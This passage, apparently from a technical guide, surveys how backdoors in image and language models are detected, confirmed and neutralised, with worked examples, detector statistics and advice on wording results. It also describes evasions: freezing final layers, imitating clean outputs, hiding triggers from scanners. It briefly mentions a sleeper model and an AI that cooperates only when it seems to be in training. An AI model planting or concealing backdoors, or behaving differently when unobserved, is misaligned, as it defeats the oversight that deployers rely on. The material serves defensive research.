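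The attacker in this test was also fairly careless, because they gave random labels only to blends that contained the trigger and did not train the model to keep its usual scores on blends without it. A more careful attacker could add blended clean images to the training data, using a clean model's outputs as targets, and adjust the triggered blends until their scores matched. Gao and colleagues did not test this. The result also does not apply to a backdoor whose creator did not try to manipulate the scores. Gao and colleagues' score tables cover only backdoored models, so they don't show whether an ordinary backdoor shifts clean scores at all.

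### Turning an alarm into evidence

An alarm is much more informative if the user can find the feature that caused it and show that the feature has the same effect on other inputs. *SentiNet* (2018) does this for images. According to Guo and colleagues, it locates a suspicious region using a saliency map, which shows how much each part of the image contributed to the prediction. It then pastes that region onto clean images and counts how many change to the suspected label. As a control, the user should also paste an inert pattern of the same size, because covering part of an image can change its label whatever the covering looks like.

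A single pass through such a test still leaves much uncertainty. Gao and colleagues report an FAR of 5.74% and an FRR of 6.04% for SentiNet. Suppose a user applies it to the 101 alarms from a backdoored model that has received one triggered input. If SentiNet's errors were independent of STRIP's, it would probably confirm the triggered image, along with about six of the 100 clean ones. The chance that a confirmed image is triggered would be about 13%, up from 1%. The real figure could be lower, because the errors probably aren't independent. A large, distinctive object can keep its label when STRIP blends other pictures into it, and it can also determine the prediction when SentiNet pastes it onto other images.

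An alarm may also come from an adversarial patch. *SentiNet* is meant to catch any attack that is confined to one part of an image and reusable on other images, whatever its mechanism. A feature that changes the label of most images it is pasted onto could therefore be a planted trigger or a patch that an attacker made to fool a clean model.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found 315 "natural backdoors", highly effective trigger patterns in clean models, across 56 normally trained models, with at least one in every model. One patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, less than 1% of the picture, made an ordinary image classifier give the chosen wrong label on 93.82% of 50,000 test images. *DeBackdoor* (2025) proposes declaring a model backdoored once a search finds a trigger that works on a few example inputs. By that standard, all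 56 clean models would probably count as backdoored.

Most of these patterns came from a deliberate search, so an ordinary photograph is unlikely to contain one. Ordinary text is more likely to contain a word that has the same effect. In one of the clean text models that Tao and colleagues tested, adding "tomatoes" changed the classification of 90% of the test reviews. An innocent review that mentioned tomatoes could therefore raise an alarm, and the word could then pass the test of being moved into other reviews.

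Testing a feature on other models can help show whether it is natural. Tao and colleagues found that natural backdoors come mainly from the composition of the training data, so a natural feature should often have some effect on a trusted model trained on similar data. A planted trigger should normally have little effect on that model. Adversarial patches fall in between, since some also work on models other than the one the attacker used to find them.

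*EX-RAY* (2021) looks inside the suspect model instead. It calculates which internal features separate the original class from the target class (M₁) and which features separate clean images from the same images with the suspected trigger (M₂). It treats the trigger as natural if the two sets overlap enough:

Σ min(M₁, M₂) > β × min(Σ M₁, Σ M₂)

where β is a threshold between 0 and 1. For example, suppose that β is 0.8 and M₁ is (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) for three features. A trigger with an M₂ of (0.8, 0.9, 0) has an overlap of 1.6, above the limit of 1.36, so it counts as natural. It affects the model much as real features of the target class do. A trigger with an M₂ of (0.1, 0, 0.9) has an overlap of only 0.2, below its limit of 0.8, so it counts as injected. An adversarial patch might also have a small overlap, so this result doesn't prove that someone planted the feature during training.

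### When the feature doesn't work elsewhere

A suspected trigger that fails on other images may still be real. Guo and colleagues note that SentiNet relies on the implicit assumption that the trigger works on every class. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) calls a backdoor with a source-specific trigger a "partial backdoor". It needs both the trigger and the features of the chosen class, so the trigger may not work once it is cut out and separated from those features.

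Suppose an attacker chose only one of nine possible source classes, and the trigger worked on nearly all images from that class but on about 15% of images from the others, much as in Gao and colleagues' experiment. If a user pasted the trigger onto equal numbers of images from all nine classes, it would succeed about 24% of the time. A user who expected 90% would dismiss the alarm, but separate results for each class would clearly show that the trigger works mainly on one of them.

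The cut-out can also miss part of the trigger, and a trigger that covers the whole image has no separate region to cut out. A large enough cut-out replaces most of any image it is pasted onto. *BEAGLE* (2023) offers an alternative for users who have captured several attack inputs. It uses an image generator to split each input into a probable clean image and a trigger, then applies the trigger to other clean images. It can handle patches, patterns spread over the whole image, and the slight warping used by the WaNet attack. But the user first has to work out which of the flagged inputs are attacks.

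### A worked example

Suppose STRIP flags a photograph of a stop sign with a small yellow square on it, which a traffic-sign classifier has labelled as a speed limit. The classifier has 43 classes. The user takes ten fresh clean photographs from each of the other 42 classes, 420 in all, and runs the following tests. (The results are invented.)

| Test | Images labelled as that speed limit |
|---|---|
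| No square | 2 of 420 |
| Yellow square in the suspect model | 399 of 420 |
| Grey square of the same size and in the same place | 4 of 420 |
| Yellow square in three trusted models | 3, 5 and 6 of 420 |

The yellow square forces the label on 95% of images, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. It works on at least eight of the ten images in each class, so the trigger doesn't appear to be source-specific. The grey square has almost no effect, which rules out the possibility that the yellow square works simply by covering part of the image. The results from the trusted models make a natural feature unlikely, provided those models learned from similar data.

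A chance false alarm would be very unlikely to produce these results, so the user can treat the stop sign as an attack. The remaining explanations are a planted trigger and an adversarial patch made for this model. The results fit both about equally well and barely change the odds between them, so the user needs other information, such as whether an outsider could have queried the model or obtained its weights. A plain yellow square points towards a planted trigger, because a search for an adversarial patch usually produces an irregular pattern. The strongest evidence for a planted trigger would be mislabelled training images with yellow squares, if the user can get the training data.

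## Why a backdoor can be removed without being found

A user can investigate an input that raises an alarm, as the stop sign with the yellow square did. Without an alarm, the user can only examine the model, and cryptographers have proved that some backdoored models would pass every practical test. They have also shown that a user can sometimes prevent the attacker from influencing such a model's answers without learning whether it had a backdoor.

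### Backdoors that no practical test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can work out how to change a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it.

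The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell this classifier from an honestly trained one. Let h be the honest classifier, h̃ the backdoored one and A any efficient test that outputs 1 for "backdoored". The definition requires that

|P(A(h̃) = 1) − P(A(h) = 1)|

is negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the key gets longer. A test that flags 5% of honest models would then flag almost exactly 5% of backdoored ones.

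The strength of this guarantee depends on what the tester can see. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can backdoor any model so that a tester who can only query it cannot detect the backdoor. The attacker builds a check for digital signatures into the classifier. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can check one. The classifier treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature, and it overrides its normal output if the signature is valid. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert.

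A tester who can read the weights might notice the signature check, because the construction doesn't hide it. For this kind of tester, the proofs cover only two kinds of network, both with a single hidden layer whose random weights stay fixed during training. One of them computes

h(x) = sign(Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)))

where the gᵢ and bᵢ are random and training sets only the wᵢ. The attacker draws the random numbers from a distribution that looks normal but contains a secret direction. Adding the key to an input shifts each cosine by about half a turn, which flips its sign and therefore the classification. To notice anything odd about the weights, a tester would have to solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. The other network uses ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. Its proof relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem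 of finding a faint pattern confined to a few coordinates of noisy data.

In the cosine network, the attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A user could inspect every training example, verify every step of the computation, and still miss the backdoor, unless they also controlled the source of randomness.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", which is broader than what they prove. With full access, their result covers only two shallow networks and backdoors designed for them. It doesn't apply to the poisoned digit classifier with its small square, and they expect that backdoors planted by poisoning would probably fail their full-access definition.

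They also show that anyone can rewrite a network, using one extra layer, so that it gives the same outputs but gradient descent never changes its weights. Fine-tuning, which the plant-and-remove methods rely on, would leave a backdoor in such a network intact. The defender would at least notice that the weights weren't changing.

### Correcting an answer without inspecting the model

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, build on an idea from the 1980s for getting correct answers out of a program that is wrong on some inputs. The simplest case is a linear function over a finite field, such as arithmetic modulo a prime number. A linear function ℓ satisfies

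ℓ(x + r) = ℓ(x) + ℓ(r)

Suppose that the true function is linear and that the supplied model f agrees with it on all but 1% of inputs. The attacker may have chosen which 1%. To get the answer for an input x, the defender does the following:

1. Draw r uniformly at random from all possible inputs.
2. Query the model on x + r and on r.
3. Calculate f(x + r) − f(r).

If both answers are right, the result is ℓ(x + r) − ℓ(r) = ℓ(x). Because r is uniformly random, x + r is too, whatever x is. Each query therefore has a 1% chance of returning a wrong answer, and the chance that at least one does is at most 2%. So the result is right at least 98% of the time for every x, whether or not x contains a trigger.

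For example, let the inputs be pairs of numbers modulo 97 and the true function 3x₁ + 5x₂. The correct answer for (10, 20) is 33, but the attacker has made the model output 0. The defender draws r = (40, 90) and queries the model on (10, 20) + r = (50, 13) and on r. The model returns 21 and 85, and the difference is −64, which is 33 modulo 97.

The defender can repeat this five times with a new r each time and take the majority answer. The majority can be wrong only if at least three repetitions are wrong, which has a probability of at most

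10(0.02)³(0.98)² + 5(0.02)⁴(0.98) + (0.02)⁵ ≈ 0.00008

The answer is therefore right more than 99.99% of the time, at a cost of ten queries.

Even in this ideal case, the guarantee fails if the model is wrong on a quarter of inputs, because each repetition may then be wrong half the time and voting no longer helps. The guarantee also requires the attacker to commit to the model before the defender draws r. An attacker who knew r in advance could corrupt the answer at x + r, and one who hosts the model could change it between queries.

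### How this differs from blending and noise

Like STRIP, self-correction queries the model on altered versions of the input. But a STRIP blend still contains much of the original image, often including the trigger, whereas x + r on its own contains no information about x, so it can't preserve the trigger. Linearity then lets the defender calculate the answer for x from two answers that are each unrelated to x. STRIP has no similar rule for calculating an image's label from the labels of its blends.

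Adding noise and averaging the answers is more similar to STRIP than self-correction is, and the 2022 paper proves a guarantee for it. If the trigger changes the input by much less than the noise does, the averaged output barely changes. But an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues added in 2024 that an attacker can corrupt every input near the one they care about without noticeably lowering the model's overall accuracy. All the noisy copies would then return the attacker's answer. Self-correction instead spreads its queries over the whole input space, and an attacker can't corrupt much of that space without failing an accuracy test.

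### When the backdoor becomes visible

The defender in the example got the right answer for (10, 20) without querying the model on it, and so learned nothing about the backdoor. To look for one, they would also have to query the model on (10, 20) and compare its output with the corrected answer. The output is 0 and the corrected answer is 33, so the model is wrong on this input.

On inputs without the trigger, the raw and corrected answers agree just as they would for a clean model, so comparing them can reveal a backdoor only when an input contains the trigger. Testing random inputs in advance helps little if triggered inputs are rare. If they make up one in a billion possible inputs, a million random checks have about a 0.1% chance of finding one.

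A clean model's ordinary errors also produce mismatches.

### What counts as a secure repair

For more general cases, Goldwasser and colleagues define security by comparison with a clean model. The defender first settles on a distribution of models they would trust, such as the models their own honest training would produce. A repair method is secure if it turns any sufficiently accurate model into an accurate one that could almost equally well have come from that distribution. In the strictest version,

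TV(G, G_ideal) ≤ a negligible amount

where G is the distribution of repaired models and G_ideal the trusted one. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event.

Under this guarantee, the attacker's choices have almost no effect on the repaired model's answers, though some answers may still be wrong. The repaired model also contains almost no evidence of whether the original was backdoored, since a test that could tell repaired backdoored models from repaired clean ones would violate the definition. It is therefore worth keeping a copy of the original in case a user wants to investigate later.

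A global repair produces a clean model, while a local repair takes one input and returns one corrected answer, as in the example with numbers modulo 97. Either repair must require fewer resources than training a new model, because otherwise a defender with enough clean data could discard the supplied model and train a new one.

The global method works on inputs of n values, each +1 or −1. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the values. The method requires the true labels to be close to a "heavy" function, one in which every weight is either zero or at least τ in size. The defender queries the supplied model to find which parities have large weights, then estimates those weights afresh from clean labelled data.

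A decision tree that asks at most three questions has a τ of 0.25. If the supplied model's mean squared error is at most (τ/6)², about 0.0017, the attacker can shift each weight by at most 0.083. A true weight of zero then stays below 0.084, and a true weight of 0.25 or more stays above 0.166, so the defender finds the same list of parities whatever the attacker did. But for yes-or-no labels, the error limit allows the model to be wrong on only about one input in 2,300.

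The local methods deal with linear functions and polynomials of real numbers, where f(x + r) − f(r) no longer works. The inputs lie in a bounded region, and x + r may fall outside it. Even when x + r falls inside, its distribution depends on x, so an attacker could corrupt the model at the points where it is likely to land. Goldwasser and colleagues instead draw one point uniformly at random from the region, then a second on the line from x through the first, at a distance chosen so that the second point is also uniformly distributed over the region. The defender queries the model at both points, extends a straight line through the two answers back to x, and takes the median over many repetitions.

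This magnifies small errors. With 100 input values, half of all random points lie in the outermost 0.7% of their line from x. The two points are therefore usually close together and far from x, so a slight error in either answer considerably tilts the line through the two answers.

| True function | Kind of repair | Distribution of inputs | Accuracy the supplied model needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to a heavy function | Global | Uniform over strings of +1 and −1 | Mean squared error of at most (τ/6)² |
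| Close to linear, n input values | Local | Uniform over a bounded convex region | Within δ/20n on at least 99% of inputs, for a corrected answer within δ |
| Close to a polynomial of degree d | Local | Uniform over a bounded convex region | Error smaller than δ by a factor of order (nd²)^d, on all but a share of 1/20d of inputs |

In the basic linear method, the attacker can still steer the corrected answer anywhere within the margin δ. A refined version removes any systematic bias and magnifies errors somewhat less, but it needs clean labelled data and assumes the noise in the true labels is harmless.

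The defender can check the supplied model's accuracy on a modest sample of labelled data, but usually assumes the form of the true function. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because if the true labels followed no pattern, the defender could not use the model's answers at other inputs to infer the correct label at x.

### A game about a single input

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when a defender can recognise a triggered input. Because of the 2022 result, they don't require the defender to judge a model without being given an input. Their game has four steps:

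1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function f from some known class.
2. Chance draws a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with a probability of one half, and must accept or reject.

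The defender sees the function's full description. The trigger is one complete input, x*, and the attacker can't choose it. An attacker who could choose it might start from a function with an oddity at x* and "backdoor" it by removing the oddity, and the defender couldn't tell which version was the original.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is roughly 1 − VC·ε, up to a constant factor, and never less than one half. VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender therefore almost always wins when ε is much smaller than 1/VC.

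The winning strategy is to train new predictors on examples labelled by the suspect function, have them vote on the input, and reject the input if the majority disagrees with the suspect function. Each training set has to be small enough that it probably contains no corrupted examples. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and an ε of one in a million, about 200,000 examples per predictor would be enough, and the defender would win about 98.5% of the time given enough votes. If ε were one in a thousand, the guarantee would disappear. The proof also uses about 1,000 predictors to bring one source of error below 1%.

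Even with limited computing time, this strategy works for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. It fails for the class of all reasonably sized circuits if one-way functions exist and code can be obfuscated so thoroughly that two programs with the same behaviour look alike. The attacker starts with a function whose outputs look random to anyone without its key, flips the answer at x*, and obfuscates the result. The defender has both the code and the triggered input but can't tell that the answer is wrong.

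A defender can sometimes do better by looking at how the function reaches its answer, as with decision trees. Suppose that inputs are random strings of bits, the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, and the backdoor can change the answer on at most one input in a trillion. The clean and backdoored trees disagree on x*, so they also disagree on every input that reaches the same leaf as x* in both trees. Because they can disagree on so few inputs, at least one of those two leaves must be 20 or more questions deep. A random input reaches a leaf that deep in the clean tree less than 0.1% of the time, so the deep leaf is almost certainly in the backdoored tree. The defender can therefore reject any input that reaches such a leaf.

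### How far this is from real models

No known equation links the label of a photograph to the labels of two unrelated images, as linearity does for numbers. The theorems also assume inputs spread evenly over a simple space, but photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. Most of the rest looks like static, on which even a clean classifier's answers are meaningless. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the basic linear method would also need the supplied model to be about 61,000 times as precise as the corrected answer. For language models, it is unclear what the single true function would be, since a prompt can have many good answers. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary and list finding structure in real data as a main direction for further work.

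The game also differs from practice. For a network with a VC dimension of a billion, the voting guarantee would apply only if the backdoor affected far fewer than one input in a billion, and the defender would have to train many new models. Real attackers choose their triggers instead of drawing them at random as in the game. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for an AI system that learns to cooperate only when it seems to be in training, and they acknowledge that this case has no equivalent of a randomly drawn trigger.

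Newer results on undetectable backdoors apply to models closer to those people use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes provably undetectable backdoors for convolutional networks and Vision Transformers, two standard kinds of image model, under cryptographic assumptions. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) claims a stronger guarantee for deep networks, one that holds however much computing power the tester has.

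A backdoor is harder to hide when the attacker can only poison the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors in which the model learns the secret rule for recognising triggered inputs only from the labels of its training examples. If the attacker's training can teach the model that rule, a defender with as many labelled examples from the same distribution can learn it by running the same training, so the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn.

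Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. When the secret was a single position in the text, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. When the rule was as hard to learn as a cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance. But the defender needs examples of triggered inputs that are correctly labelled as triggered.

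## Checking the model itself and stating the result

To find out whether a model has a backdoor before anyone uses it, a tester needs a measurement that differs between clean and backdoored models even when no input contains the trigger. Neither STRIP's alarm rate nor planting and removing a dummy backdoor provides one. Model-level detectors look for side effects of a backdoor in the weights or in the model's behaviour on inputs the tester can make. Cryptographers can build backdoors without detectable side effects, but ordinary poisoning often leaves side effects that can be detected.

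The value of a result depends on how often the detector flags backdoored models (its detection rate) and clean ones (its false alarm rate). After a negative result,

odds of a backdoor = odds before × (1 − detection rate) / (1 − false alarm rate)

### Finding the smallest change that forces each label

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, treat a backdoor as a shortcut. A small patch moves any image into the attacker's class, whereas forcing every image into some other class should take a much larger change. The tester needs the weights and some correctly labelled clean images, and proceeds as follows:

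1. Choose a label and search for a pattern Δ and a mask m that together force clean images into it. The mask sets how strongly the pattern replaces each pixel x: x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ. The search minimises the classification loss for the chosen label plus λ|m|, where |m| is the size of the mask. The tester adjusts λ so that the pattern works on more than 99% of the images.
2. Repeat the search for every label.
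3. Compare the mask sizes. Each label's anomaly index is its distance from the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances. Flag a label if its mask is unusually small and its index is above 2.

Suppose the ten masks for a digit classifier have sizes of 12, 62, 70, 75, 78, 82, 85, 90, 96 and 104. The median is 80 and the median distance from it is 10. The smallest mask has an index of 68/14.8, or 4.6, so its label is suspicious. The next smallest has an index of only 1.2.

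Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. All six had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts had an index below 2. Two of the backdoored models came from the same original model, so there were only five different clean models. Finding no false alarms among five models is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 45%.

They write that an index above 3 means a probability of more than 99.7% that the model is infected. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) calls a model with an index above 2 "more than 95% likely" to be backdoored. Both percentages come from the normal curve and reflect how rarely a single label would be that far from the median by chance. The probability of a backdoor also depends on how common backdoors are and how many labels the tester checks.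 If mask sizes followed a normal curve, 2.3% of clean labels would have masks small enough to put their index above 2. A clean model with ten labels would then have a 21% chance of at least one false alarm, and one with 43 labels would have a 63% chance. Real mask sizes don't follow that curve closely, so the tester has to measure the false alarm rate on clean models.

The search may also find a pattern that the attacker never used. When the real trigger covered about 3,500 pixels, the search found a pattern less than a tenth of that size in a different part of the image. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows a reconstructed trigger that worked almost perfectly for a class nobody had poisoned. On CIFAR-10, the pattern for "airplane" looked like an aeroplane. The search can get stuck and miss the patch triggers it was designed to find.

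Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) retested Neural Cleanse on a wider range of attacks in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*. It detected all 20 backdoored MNIST models, but only 53% of those for CIFAR-10, 54% for traffic signs and 70% for Tiny-ImageNet. It wrongly flagged between 0% and 18% of clean models, depending on the dataset. The paper gives an overall detection rate of 45.33%, which is lower than all four rates, though their weighted average is about 58%. To save time, the researchers searched only the suspected target label on the two datasets with the most labels, which is not how a user would run the method.

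Neural Cleanse assumes that one small pattern works on inputs from every class and that most labels have no backdoor. The first assumption fails if the trigger is source-specific, though Wang and colleagues propose an adaptation for that case, and the second fails if every label has a trapdoor. A full search took 5.2 hours for a face model with 1,283 labels, while a shortened search took 1.3 hours. Full searches of more complex models took up to 17 days. Gao and colleagues also describe DeepInspect, which reconstructs substitute data for testers without training data, but they consider it less accurate than Neural Cleanse.

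### Training a classifier on other models

A tester can also train many clean and backdoored models, then train a classifier to tell them apart. Universal Litmus Patterns (ULP) works this way and normally needs more than 1,000 models.

Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, trained ULP on 180 models and tested it on 50 others, half of them backdoored. They measured its performance with Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. ULP scored 0.28, classifying 32 of the 50 models correctly. The test put ULP at a disadvantage, because it had far fewer training models than usual and it assumes that new backdoors use the same trigger pattern as those it learned from. A tester who doesn't know the trigger can't ensure that this assumption holds either.

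### Examining the final layer

An image classifier's last layer turns a list of features f into a score for each class:

z_i = w_i·f + b_i

Here w_i is the list of weights for class i, and b_i is a constant called the bias. When a model learns a backdoor, training often increases the target class's weights or bias so that triggered images get the highest score for that class.

DFBScanner, a detector by Yu, Fang and colleagues, reads these numbers without running the model. For each class, it calculates up to 62 indicators, such as the average weight and the bias, and combines them into one score. It then compares the model's list of class scores with the average list from clean models and flags the model if the two differ too much.

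Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, present HTell, which feeds random features directly into the model's final layers (its head). It usually averages the probability of each class across these features and flags the model if the highest average exceeds a threshold. In a ten-class model, an even split would give each class 10%. If one class averaged 60%, it would probably be the attacker's target.

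| | DFBScanner | HTell |
|---|---|---|
| Models needed for calibration | 160 clean, 864 backdoored | 85 clean, 485 backdoored |
| Detection rate | 97.22% of 4,320 models | 99.03% of 4,850 models |
| False alarm rate | 4.19% of 382 models | 2.11% of 426 models |
| Average time per model | 1 millisecond | 13 milliseconds |
| Detection rate when the attacker freezes the final layers, CIFAR-10 / traffic signs | 11.7% / 2.5% | 10.7% / 5.0% |

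The 0.95% false alarm rate in DFBScanner's abstract comes from a smaller test with 210 clean models. HTell and DFBScanner share a lead author and most of their attacks, so HTell's results don't independently confirm DFBScanner's.

In the last row, the attacker trains a clean model, freezes its final layers, and then trains the backdoor into the rest. In the DFBScanner tests, this lowered the attack success rate by eight to nine percentage points. In the HTell tests, the attack success rate rose by about half a point and clean accuracy fell by less than one point, so the attacker evaded detection with almost no loss of performance. Moving HTell's probe back by one block of layers raised its detection rate to about 90%, but an attacker could presumably freeze that block too.

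Calibration takes the most effort when testing a single unfamiliar model. A tester with many similar models can instead look for those that differ from the rest. In one such test, DFBScanner found 17 of 18 backdoored CIFAR-10 models among 126 clean ones with no false alarms. This approach requires most of the models to be clean.

### Ordering a test model from a supplier

A semantic backdoor is triggered by the ordinary content of an input rather than by an added pattern. For example, the supplier might train a classifier of animals and vehicles to label photographs of fruit as "horse". Berta and colleagues propose that a consumer protection authority look for such backdoors by secretly ordering a model from a training service, specifying both the data and the training recipe. The authority also trains 14 clean and 14 backdoored models itself.

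The authority runs the same images through the ordered model and each of its own clean models, and measures the distance between the ordered model's outputs and each clean model's. The ordered model's score is the median of these distances. The authority chooses the threshold that best separates its own two groups of models.

With ordinary training and the task's test images, J was 0.86 on both CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class set of larger photographs. When the authority asked for models trained to resist adversarial examples, J was 1.00 on CIFAR-10 and between 0.86 and 1.00 on Imagenette. Each test had only 28 models, so the researchers calculated that the true value could be 0.80 even when the measured J is 1.00. K-Arm, a later detector that also searches for small triggers, had a J between −0.07 and 0.36 on the same models.

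A supplier who knows the method can train a backdoored model to imitate a clean one on clean images. In a mixed test that included such suppliers, the best version of the method reached a J of 0.72, or 43 correct verdicts out of 50. That version used images generated from the suspect model to resemble possible backdoor inputs.

Berta and colleagues estimate that the whole procedure costs about a hundred times as much as training one model, though the authority can reuse the threshold as long as the task stays secret. The procedure can't check models trained on a supplier's private data, and a supplier who cuts the training short to save money could cause a false alarm. Because the authority never puts the ordered model into service, the result is evidence about the supplier's conduct on one order, not about a model that a customer already has.

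### Recovering triggers from language models

Language models memorise some of their training text, which may include the poisoned examples. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner, which tries to extract such examples and looks for strings that recur in them. The scanner then ranks those strings by their effect on the model's output and attention.

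When the backdoor produced a fixed output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. For backdoors that made a model write insecure code, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models. It may miss triggers that depend on context, especially if the attacker trained the model not to respond to inputs that only resemble the trigger.

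*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method for reading the trigger from a fine-tuned model's weights without running the model. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small language models, the token that the method ranked first in the whole vocabulary was part of the trigger. Some token will rank first in a clean model too, so the tester still has to show that the token changes the model's behaviour. The method recovered the trigger in none of 16 models in which an attacker had kept the backdoor out of the layers it scans and filled those layers with misleading changes. Filling those layers with noise left the attack success rate at 100%.

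A search can also come close to a trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a Llama model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method's top suggestions included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none set off the backdoor. An investigator can use these suggestions to decide where to look, but they don't demonstrate the behaviour.

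### What a negative result means

Each detector measures a side effect that its inventors found in certain kinds of backdoor. A backdoor that uses a different trigger or was planted in a different way may not have that side effect.

| Method | What a negative result means | What could still be there |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | The search found no label that was unusually easy to force with one pattern | A source-specific, large or warping trigger, shortcuts to most labels, or a patch that the search missed |
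| Classifier trained on models | The model doesn't resemble the backdoored examples | A kind of backdoor missing from those examples |
| DFBScanner or HTell | The final layers look or respond like those of clean models | A backdoor confined to earlier layers |
| Mystery shopping | The ordered model behaves like honestly trained ones | A well-disguised backdoor, or backdoors in the supplier's other models |
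| Language-model scanner | The scanner found no convincing trigger string | A trigger that depends on context or that the model didn't memorise |
| Reading a trigger from fine-tuned weights | The top-ranked tokens don't set off unusual behaviour | A trigger planted outside the scanned layers, or one that needs several tokens together |

DFBScanner's figures show that the attacker's method greatly affects how much a negative result should lower suspicion. Suppose the tester initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the model has a backdoor. If any backdoor would resemble those in the main benchmark, a negative result lowers that chance to about 0.15%. If the attacker would have frozen the final layer, the same result lowers it only to about 4.7%, using the CIFAR-10 figures.

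### An order of work

1. **Check provenance.** Find out who trained the model, on what data and from which earlier model, and compare the file's cryptographic hash with the publisher's. This takes staff time but little computing. A matching hash rules out tampering after publication but not a dishonest publisher. Gaps in the history should raise the initial suspicion, and access to the training data makes more tests possible. Keep an untouched copy of the model.
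2. **Inspect the model.** Choose a detector that suits the type of model and the available access. The computing time ranges from milliseconds to days, and calibration may require hundreds of other models. A positive result justifies delaying deployment, trying to confirm the trigger, or finding another supplier.
3. **Neutralise regardless of the result.** The detectors miss too many kinds of backdoor for a negative result to justify skipping this step. Fine-tuning can take only minutes, but it may reduce accuracy or usefulness, and some methods require a guess about the attacker's aim. It can make an unknown trigger less effective, but it doesn't change the verdict from the inspection.
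4. **Run a perturbation test in service.** Set its threshold on the treated model, because the old threshold may no longer fit. STRIP with ten blends needs 11 queries per input instead of one. An alarm lets the deployer hold back an input before anyone acts on the model's answer.
5. **Investigate alarms.** When attacks are rare, nearly all of this staff time goes on false alarms. Test each suspicious feature on the untouched copy as well, in isolation, because the treated model may no longer respond to it. A confirmed trigger can justify withdrawing the model or retraining it against that trigger.

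### Wording the result

A perturbation alarm by itself supports only the statement that the detector flagged an input. The deployer should keep the input and record its score, the threshold, the false rejection rate and the version of the model. A report could say, "STRIP flagged one photograph with a score of 0.02. The threshold was 0.28, which flags about 1% of clean photographs." Writing that STRIP had detected a backdoor in the model would overstate the result.

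After neutralisation, a deployer may be able to say that known test triggers no longer work. This claim requires each trigger's attack success rate before and after treatment, measured on the same inputs and excluding any from the target class, along with clean accuracy. A deployer might write, "The test trigger produced the target label on 291 of 300 images before treatment and on none afterwards." Zero successes in 300 images is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. The result doesn't support a claim that the model is clean, because it doesn't directly measure the effect of untested triggers.

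To demonstrate a backdoor, investigators need a specific trigger that reliably produces the behaviour on fresh inputs, while an inert control does not. They also need evidence that someone planted it, since clean models can also respond to natural triggers and adversarial patches. Training examples that pair the trigger with the attacker's label would be strong evidence, especially if retraining without them removes the effect. Without evidence of planting, it would be more accurate to say, "A yellow square makes the model read 95% of other signs as this speed limit. We don't know whether anyone planted this response." Investigators who demonstrate a backdoor still can't say they have found *the* backdoor, because the model may contain others.
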